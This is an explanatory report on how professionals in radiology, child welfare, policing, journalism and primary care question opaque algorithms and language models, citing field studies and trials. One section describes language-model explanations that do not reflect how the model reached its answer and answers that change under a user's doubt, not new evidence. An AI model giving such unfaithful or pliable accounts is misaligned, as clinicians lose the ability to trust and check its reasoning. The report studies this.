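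Holding clinicians responsible for a diagnosis improves care only if they can check the result. A radiologist can look again at a circled spot on a CT scan. But if a radiographer cannot diagnose osteoarthritis, the threat of blame from the hospital will not give them that ability. A pediatric radiologist who cannot confirm a bone age with the reference book has a milder form of the same problem.

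Fear of blame can also push doctors towards whichever mistake is easier to defend. If the London arbitrators had accepted every flag for fear of lawsuits, more healthy women would have gone through anxiety and unnecessary tests.

Blaming the doctor also gives no one else a reason to improve the tool. Manufacturers decide how to label the training images, and hospitals decide whether to test the software locally, how to display its results and how much time to allow for checking them. Anyone who can easily prevent an error should have a reason to do so, even if a doctor might have caught it later.

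Doctors can remain responsible for careless readings while manufacturers are responsible for defective software and hospitals for unsafe procedures. The new Directive partly works this way, because it adds the manufacturer's liability to the doctor's without replacing it. But compensation comes after an injury, and Alfa needed either the training to judge the X-ray or a radiologist to ask before speaking to the patient.

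## Do professionals outside medicine question opaque tools in the same way?

Call screeners at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have to recommend whether the county should investigate a family. They have the caller's account, the family's records and an unexplained risk score. Professionals in police stations, courts, newsrooms, banks and personnel departments have worked with comparable tools. The fieldwork on these tools dates from 2011 to about 2021, and some of them were much simpler than the neural networks used in radiology.

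### A risk score for a phone call

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report about the child. A call screener runs the tool, sees a score from 1 to 20, and makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides whether to investigate. If the score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" instruction to investigate, though a supervisor can override it.

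In the tool's first months, a technical fault made some database searches return zeros, so parts of a family's history were missing from the calculation. This let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study what workers did with wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen. The two were usually equal or close, but sometimes the difference moved a family into or out of the mandatory group. The researchers analysed 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, starting before the county had the tool.

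Workers chose to investigate 66 per cent of the referrals shown on screen as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those given that label by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

The investigations suggest these were good decisions. Among investigated families with scores in that range, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. The score is unlikely to have directly influenced the caseworkers who carry out the investigations, because they do not see it (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*).

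The workers may not have spotted the errors. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58 per cent of the referrals that it would have labelled mandatory, compared with about 45 per cent of all referrals. They read the records that the tool used and also listened to the callers. Someone who relied mostly on that evidence would depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even if they never noticed an error.

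The scores still influenced the workers' decisions, and the figure rose from 58 per cent to 71 per cent after the tool arrived. Because the workers also used their own judgment, the fault could do less harm. Even so, they followed a mistaken mandatory instruction more than half the time.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the correct records were still available and that the workers had learned the job without a score. New recruits might not do as well. The researchers add that if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

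### Guessing what drives the score

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline about five years after the tool was introduced. Over two weeks they spent 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions with it.

The county publishes documents about the tool, but it deliberately told its staff little about how the model worked. Managers feared that workers who knew would enter data selectively to get the score they wanted. The workers investigated for themselves. Before running the tool, they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" and then compare their guesses with the result. They discussed surprising scores across the open office. Some calculated the score with and without a particular relative in the report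 to see how much that person's records affected it.

This goes further than the "AI interrogation practices" at Urbanside, where radiologists re-examined the patient's images but could not experiment on the software. Changing one input and rerunning the tool shows that input's effect only if the score would otherwise have stayed the same. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 when the inputs had apparently not changed. If that can happen, comparing two runs gives much weaker evidence of an input's effect.

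The workers' theories were often right, but not always:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | They did |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely true |
| Receiving public welfare raises the score | The model had not used welfare records since November 2018 |
| More people in a report raise the score | True of parents and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it |
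| The current allegation hardly matters (some workers) | Broad types of allegation had counted since 2018 |

The workers may have been less mistaken about how the number of children affects the score than the table suggests. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an original version of the tool that scored every child in a report and displayed the highest score. A family with four children had four chances of a high score, which could outweigh a small deduction for family size. It is unclear whether the later version worked the same way.

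Workers used these theories to decide which scores to discount. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, and each report can push the score up. A screener who knows this, and has spoken to the parents, has a good reason to override a high score. In another case, workers rejected a high score because they attributed it to the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Similarly, knowing that their software looked at each mammogram view separately helped the Danish radiologists Perle Møhl studied to judge its results.

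Workers could not reason this way about scores between about 10 and 14. They could not tell what had produced a middling score and generally disregarded it. In this range, the lack of an explanation does seem to have contributed to something close to dismissal. One screener said she would pay more attention to the score if she knew more about how the tool produced it. But a middling score might be of little use even with an explanation, because it doesn't point clearly towards either decision.

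Some disagreements arose because the tool assessed something different from what the workers wanted to know, rather than because of errors. The workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool made a prediction about the next two years. One screener also objected to its use of removal as the predicted outcome, because only the child-welfare system can remove a child, so its involvement with a family makes removal more likely. The tool's ground truth therefore reflects what the authorities did as well as how much danger the child was in. In radiology, a doctor and a nodule detector may disagree about a spot, but both are assessing the same thing.

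### Did the overrides make decisions fairer?

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the Allegheny workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. One worker, for example, thought that a prison sentence from ten years earlier was no longer relevant. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool and found that it did not significantly change the disparities. Both findings can be true if the tool alone would have widened the disparities and the workers prevented this.

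Professional discretion does not always have this effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human errors had made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offenders.

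### Use on paper and use in practice

At the Allegheny hotline, supervisors who overrode a mandatory instruction had to write an explanation. They rarely got a useful reply, and some workers found the replies dismissive or even hostile. An analytics team also discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. No one told the workers how many were acceptable, but some felt there had been too many in certain months. One said, "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

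Some workers therefore agreed with scores they thought were wrong. They also believed they disagreed less than before, partly because they had given up hope that their feedback would improve the tool. In a usage log, this resignation would look like growing agreement, so it is another possible reason for a fall in overrides, besides learning, complacency and better software.

People can also be wrong about how much a score affects them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her see a high score and change her recommendation from not investigating a family to investigating it. "I have to recommend it," she said, although the score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory.

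Angèle Christin, a Stanford researcher, found the opposite gap, in which organisations displayed their use of data but many of their staff ignored it. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) describes her fieldwork. She observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then began gathering information on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. She also interviewed journalists, judges, lawyers and probation officers.

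Newsroom managers put traffic-tracking software on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow how their stories did. Some writers never looked, and a few avoided the software on principle. Many judges and prosecutors also did not use the scores that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. Counting installations would have overstated how much either profession relied on algorithms.

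Opacity may help explain what happened in the courts. The code behind such tools is often a company secret, and many people in criminal justice doubted commercial products. But one former prosecutor objected to the data used to produce the scores, and explaining the calculation would not have resolved that objection. Opacity explains even less about the newsrooms, because a count of an article's visitors needs no explanation, and one writer avoided the figures because they were stressful.

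### The officers who replaced the predictions

Police managers in the Netherlands followed advice that they believed came from an algorithm, long after the intelligence officers who prepared it had largely stopped using the algorithm. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) describe this in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, and Waardenburg's dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives a fuller account. Between October 2016 and April 2019, Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing the officers at one police station in a large city and conducted 33 formal interviews with officers, managers and data scientists.

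The tool, called the Crime Anticipation System, predicted a week ahead where and when burglaries and other common crimes were most likely. It coloured the riskiest squares on a map without any explanation. The managers hardly looked at the map and left it to the intelligence officers, who had previously done low-status work searching police databases for colleagues.

The officers first copied the predictions into long lists, which the managers found too vague to use. The data scientists who had built the system wanted the officers to add likely causes, such as poor locks in a certain street, so the officers asked why the system had chosen a particular square. The data scientists gave them the list of variables but could not, or would not, say which ones had mattered in a given case. One officer, Wendy, said that even knowing the top three would help.

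The officers then looked for causes in old police reports. They worked out that the system assigned each burglary to the start of the period in which it could have happened. If the residents had been out from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., the system counted the burglary as happening at 8 a.m., which helped explain why so many predictions were for the morning. When the officers suggested a better method, the data scientists told them that the existing one was the only scientifically proven option.

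Over time the officers went from explaining the predictions to selecting them. They cut an average of 28 time slots to five and 56 locations to two, dropped predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as possible suspects. Eventually they had their own spreadsheet tool built, which summarised past crimes but made no predictions. They formed a view from this tool and consulted the official system mainly to support that view. The managers received a single slide of advice with no source given, usually acted on it, and never noticed the change.

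This case is some of the best evidence for the opacity explanation. The officers tried hard to understand the predictions, failed, and turned to something they could explain. But they had also found apparent errors that the data scientists refused to discuss, and the managers had made clear that they wanted short answers. The arrangement also benefited the officers, who won a regular place at management meetings as the only people who seemed to understand the system.

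Nobody compared the officers' advice with the system's, so it is unknown which was better. The officers dropped a burglary prediction because there had been no burglary the week before, which may have been unwise given that the system drew on three years of data. Burglaries in the station's area had fallen by 47 per cent in a year while the officers were still editing the predictions, and the managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that burglars may have moved on to other crimes.

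### Opacity that an organisation could have removed

The Dutch system did not have to be so mysterious. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight. For each square, the model calculated a total from 47 variables and turned it into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x₁ might be the number of recent burglaries and b₁ its weight, so b₁x₁ is how much recent burglaries add to the total. Comparing each contribution with that for an average square would have produced the top three that Wendy wanted. The list could mislead where variables overlap, as the numbers of male and female residents do, and it would not have proved what caused the crimes, but it would have answered her question about the calculation. The data scientists still maintained that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning.

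Allegheny County had also published enough about its model for Kawakami and colleagues to check whether the workers' beliefs about it were correct. In both places, the tools were opaque to staff largely because of decisions about what to show them. Radiology's neural networks would be harder to make transparent in this way.

Professionals can also leave a tool unexamined by habit. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years with four groups in an investment bank and found two distinct ways of validating financial analyses. Some bankers examined how their analytical tools worked, while others took the numbers as given. As at Urbanside, people in the same organisation treated their tools very differently.

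### Expert judgment in a hiring tool

Developers sometimes hope to avoid such problems by leaving the experts out. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) spent two years following developers who were building a machine-learning system to select job candidates at a large international organisation. The system was meant to learn from data and judge candidates better than recruiters could. The developers originally wanted to get the experts "out the loop", but they ended up alternating between excluding expert knowledge and bringing it back, because the system had to be relevant to the people doing the hiring.

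The findings on recruiters are more positive than those on bank loan officers. *Hiring algorithms*, a chapter by the same three researchers based on a field study of an AI hiring tool, found that personnel staff did not see the tool as a threat to their expertise and used its arrival to reshape their own role.

### How these workplaces differ from a reading room

The hotline and the police station offer the most detailed comparisons with radiology:

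| | Radiology | Allegheny hotline | Dutch police station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to re-examine | The scan, earlier images, medical history | Family records and the caller's account | Reports of past crimes |
| Whether outcomes become known | Sometimes, after a biopsy or years of follow-up | Partly, mainly when the county investigates | Rarely |
| Who interprets the result | Usually the radiologist who signs the report | A call screener and a supervisor | Intelligence officers, on behalf of managers |
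| What an override may bring | A lawsuit over missed disease | Paperwork and scrutiny from the analytics team | No consequence, since managers did not notice |

Hotline workers could correct a wrong score because they had the family's records, much as Urbanside's lung radiologists could return to the CT scan. The Dutch officers also had plenty of data, but reports of past burglaries cannot show whether there will be one on a given day. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where there is in principle a truth to find now, from predictions about what people will do. Looking again can reveal a nodule because it is already in the lung, but rechecking the data cannot remove the uncertainty from a forecast.

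Outcomes are also harder to learn outside medicine. If the county doesn't investigate a family and hears nothing more, the child may be safe, or may have been harmed without anyone reporting it. If officers patrol a street and no burglary follows, they may have prevented one, or the prediction may have been wrong. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Radiologists may have to wait years, but a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually.

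Quick feedback doesn't guarantee that people will use a tool. Journalists could see within minutes how many people were reading an article, but some ignored the figures. Those journalists may have cared more about other measures of good work.

Intermediaries can make an opaque tool usable, as Duke's nurses did with the sepsis scores. The doctors there knew the scores came from a computer, but the Dutch managers did not know they were following the intelligence officers' judgment, so they could not weigh it properly. Evaluating the algorithm by the managers' results would therefore have measured the officers' judgment instead.

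The pressure on people who override a tool also differs between radiology and the hotline. A radiologist may be sued years after an override. Hotline workers felt pressure within a month, and it depended on how often they overrode the tool, regardless of whether they were right. Kawakami and colleagues do not report that anyone was punished. But if a child came to harm after an override, the high score would probably count against the supervisor, who could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system that the county had chosen.

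Agreeing with every high score would protect the supervisor, but the county would investigate more families and, by one screener's estimate, need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers. The county can't tell whether its staff's overrides are careless or sensible without learning what happened to the children in the families it decided not to investigate, and for many of them it has no way to find out.

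## What changes when the tool is a language model that gives reasons?

Urbanside's radiologists could not ask their software why it had circled a spot. A doctor who uses a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can type that question and get a written reply. If doctors dismissed the earlier tools' marks and scores mainly because they came without reasons, they should engage much more with language models.

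The doctor also has more influence over the result. An image tool runs the same analysis on every scan, but with a chat tool the doctor decides whether to ask, what to ask and which facts to include. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may describe the patient's cough but leave out the swollen leg that points to a blood clot, so the model can't take it into account. Some hospital versions reduce this problem by reading the patient's record directly, and one in Kenya comments on the record without being asked.

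### Where the written reasons come from

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step, a neural network takes in all the text so far and gives each possible next piece a probability. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces the reasons for a diagnosis in the same way as the diagnosis, and no step checks those reasons against the calculation that produced the diagnosis.

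A language model's written reasons can influence its diagnosis only if it writes them first, because each new word depends on the words before it. Even then, the reasons may omit something important. Suppose a record contains an old note reading "probable pneumonia", and the model answers "pneumonia", giving fever and cough as its reasons. Someone could delete the note and run the question again several times, since the model's choice of words is partly random. If the answer usually changes to a blood clot, the note influenced the original diagnosis even though the written reasons didn't mention it.

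Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, a 2024 paper, found that GPT-4 could imitate the ways doctors commonly reason without becoming less accurate. The paper argues that this gives doctors a way to judge whether an answer is likely to be correct. But a model's ability to imitate a style of reasoning on request doesn't show that its explanations are faithful.

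A reason can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If the model cites a high calcium level, the doctor can check the level whether or not it affected the answer. Faithfulness matters more when the doctor wants to know whether the model has made a particular kind of mistake, such as repeating an earlier doctor's guess. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't settle this, because the reply is newly generated text and the doctor's doubt is now part of the input. The model may change its answer because of that doubt rather than any new evidence.

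### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

In the best-known early trial, run between 29 November and 29 December 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their ordinary reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the physicians were fully qualified specialists and 24 were still in training, and each had an hour for up to six cases. They earned marks for the possible diagnoses they listed, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they chose.

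The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their scores barely changed even though GPT-4 could explain its answers in writing and scored 92 per cent working alone.

The researchers suggested that doctors had written poor questions, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Dismissing correct suggestions would closely resemble what happened with the mammography software at Urbanside. But the trial tested none of these explanations, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, took up the possibility that poor questions were the problem and gave clinicians a custom version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a case with them.

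A second trial of the ordinary chat version had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to care for patients in five cases, with half of the physicians using GPT-4. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. In the diagnosis trial, doctors with GPT-4 had spent slightly less time per case than those without it (519 seconds against 565). The physicians in the second trial may have used the extra two minutes to weigh the model's suggestions. But the two trials also had different tasks and marking schemes, so comparing them can't show whether the extra time led to the better result.

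GPT-4 is now a very old model. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

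Such a test is closer to real diagnosis than a written case with all the facts laid out. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a separate Microsoft paper from 2025, describes an earlier test of this kind. The doctor or AI started with a short summary and had to request each further finding from a second model, which revealed only what was requested. The AI system MAI-DxO simulated a panel of physicians who proposed diagnoses and chose tests.

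Microsoft's study compared AI with physicians and did not test physicians using AI, so it cannot show whether a doctor with MAI-DxO would get close to 83 per cent or, like the doctors in 2023, stay near their own score. With a tool this accurate, though, a doctor who dismisses its answer is more likely to be rejecting a correct one.

### Deliberate mistakes in fluent advice

Doctors who accept good advice more readily may also accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. The advice was free of errors for one group,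 but the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into the other group's advice.

Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group, according to Patel, a physician who writes a newsletter on health technology. The group given flawed advice was also 18.3 percentage points less likely to put the correct diagnosis first. Its advice contained mistakes in only three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the overall gap of 11.6 points would mean a gap of about 23 points on the cases with flawed advice.

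Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm from wrong advice compared with right advice. It doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. Half the cases contained serious mistakes, which is probably a far higher rate than doctors would see with a current model. But the physicians should have been well protected, because they had trained for 20 hours, chose whether to consult the tool, and could reject anything it produced.

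In the 2024 chest X-ray experiment, boxes and similar cases did little to protect doctors from wrong advice, and written advice did no better here. A well-written paragraph may even be harder to reject than a circle on an image, because a misplaced circle at least shows the doctor healthy tissue.

### What clinicians ask, and what they check

Hospital logs can now show what clinicians type into a language model. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built into its patient records and opened to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025. Diagnostic radiology was one of the two departments that used it most. In about 30 per cent of queries, clinicians asked for a summary, and in another 28 per cent they looked for something in the record, such as whether the patient had recently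 had chemotherapy.

About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions consisted of one question and one answer. Shah and colleagues infer that clinicians use the tool more to find and summarize information than to reason through a case.

The researchers broke 719 summaries into separate claims and compared each claim with the record. On average, a summary contained 2.33 claims that the record did not support: 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half the summaries had no more than one such claim. In an earlier sample, the typical errors were events in the wrong order, confused numbers and actions credited to the wrong person. The training video stressed verifying answers, but only about 5 per cent of users gave feedback on them. The hospital would therefore learn of few errors from feedback, even if clinicians were catching them.

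Duke University's hospitals have gone further in making answers easy to check, with a tool called Scout. Every claim in its answers links to the note or test result behind it. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 80,465 tasks that 2,635 people gave Scout between September 2025 and August 2026. Scout does not recommend diagnoses or treatments. During the study it had no memory from one task to the next, so clinicians could not hold a conversation with it, though its popularity suggests that many of them did not need to.

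Summaries were again the most common request, at 40 per cent. In about 45 per cent of tasks, clinicians used a saved instruction or one they had already applied to another patient. Reusing instructions is sensible for routine work, but it is very different from questioning a surprising result.

In April 2026, clinicians at Duke testing a task that drafted discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. A link would have led to the right note, but the reader would still have had to redo the sum. The developers caught the problem before any faulty summary reached a patient's record, and instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses.

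Many doctors also use tools from outside their hospital. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites an NBC report that about 65 per cent of US doctors used OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers medical questions with citations, across almost 27 million patient encounters in April 2026. Currier's blog, which reproduces part of the NBC report, quotes a researcher who found that 60 per cent of searches concern clinical decisions, such as the right treatment for a patient with several conditions.

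Most of the doctors NBC asked said they opened the cited sources only after an unexpected result. As with Urbanside's lung radiologists, this habit saves time but misses any mistake that the doctor and the tool both make. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the tool often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them. It also found that some answers with accurate citations contained misinterpretations, which a doctor would have to read the source to catch.

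Clinicians can read a model's answers critically when asked to judge them. In Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), *MedArena*, 357 clinicians asked their own questions, compared answers from two models and chose the better one. About a third of the questions were about medical facts, another third about treatment, and a fifth about the diagnosis of a particular case. One clinician rejected an answer about a microscope image because it described a balloon-shaped structure, when the image showed a tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease. Another noticed a reference that didn't seem to exist.

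Only about 20 per cent of these conversations went beyond the first answer, a similar share to Stanford's. Clinicians explained 153 of their 1,571 choices in writing. About a third of these explanations praised depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. They may have taken accuracy for granted when both answers seemed right. But a fluent model can supply any amount of detail, whether or not its answer is correct.

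### Traffic lights in Nairobi

A chat tool helps only if the doctor thinks to use it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, found this with its first language-model tool, AI Consult, which gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* combines records from February to October 2024 with interviews and focus groups involving 42 staff. Clinicians used the tool in 21.7 per cent of 258,106 visits, though the share rose from 4 to 47 per cent over the period. They decided whether to use it partly by how complex they thought the case was. The researchers warn that overconfident clinicians will use it too rarely.

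Penda therefore rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviewed the visit so far and returned a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green meant no concerns. Yellow showed a bell icon that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, but they did not have to change anything.

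Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that much depended on small details of this design. In an early version, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. The researchers shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the system was too slow in real use, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

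From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians at 15 clinics, in a study covering 39,849 visits. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern under supervision for a year. Independent physicians rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI. The table shows approximate error rates from March onwards, calculated from the relative reductions and the numbers of visits per avoided error that Korom and colleagues report.

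| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The raters saw only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Raters who judged the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped run it.

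The first month's results are the most informative for the dispute over explanations. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved in both groups, by running the software invisibly for clinicians who didn't have the tool. At the start, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in each group ended this way. Clinicians who could see a warning, a written reason and a suggested action were resolving hardly more problems than clinicians who saw nothing.

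Penda's managers thought most of the warnings were good, so they tried to change how clinicians worked. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. They also asked clinicians to fill in the record during the visit instead of afterwards, so that a warning would arrive before the patient collected the medicine. The share of visits left in red fell to 20 per cent with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 per cent without it.

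In the first month, clinicians with the tool also made 6 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 4 per cent fewer treatment errors than the others, but these differences could be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, the reductions were 16 and 13 per cent. Coaching and a better order of work probably explain much of the improvement, but the software also became faster and more reliable, and early on its red warnings had not always been visible. In one early case, the software issued several red warnings that an infant needed oxygen. The infant died, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings.

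The extra checking took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the software ran most often. Some clinicians complained of too many prompts or of advice that didn't fit Kenyan guidelines. One clinician kept getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

### A randomised trial at the same clinics

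The trial that followed, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no clear benefit to patients' health. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit. Reviewers did rate the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had AI Consult.

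An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 warnings completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in 284 cases. Even if all 284 were among the 805 warnings that clinicians followed partly or not at all, the panel did not think the choice was justified for at least 521 of those warnings.

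Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The tool gave written reasons for every warning, and the warnings were usually sound. Clinicians still often did not follow good advice, and missing explanations cannot account for that. However, the panel worked from records, and a clinician may have known something that wasn't in them, such as that the patient could not afford a test.

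### Does conversation replace the old ways of probing?

The lung scans at Urbanside were independent of the software, so doctors could use them to show that it was wrong. A doctor who asks a language model to justify its answer gets only more output from the model they doubt. The exchange feels like consulting a colleague, but a colleague has usually examined the patient or the images and can be asked to justify their opinion by what they saw.

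Conversation is most useful when it leads the doctor back to independent evidence. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. AI Consult displayed a yellow box with an instruction to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri examined the child without questioning the software, and she probably wouldn't have asked a chatbot about what she thought was a cold.

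Language models allow one kind of probing that Urbanside's radiologists lacked. A doctor can remove a fact from the question, start a fresh chat and see whether the answer changes, as the Allegheny call screeners did when they recalculated a score without a particular relative. This tests the model's behaviour without relying on the reasons it gives. It takes several attempts, though, and in the logs from Stanford and MedArena, most clinicians appear to stop after the first answer.

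For now, talking with a language model mostly resembles the older ways of probing a tool and seldom replaces them. It could help most where experts previously had nothing left to examine. If Urbanside's bone-age software had written that the growth plates in the fingers looked nearly closed, Dr D could have looked at the fingers again. Even if that statement had little to do with how the software reached its figure, she could have checked whether it was true.
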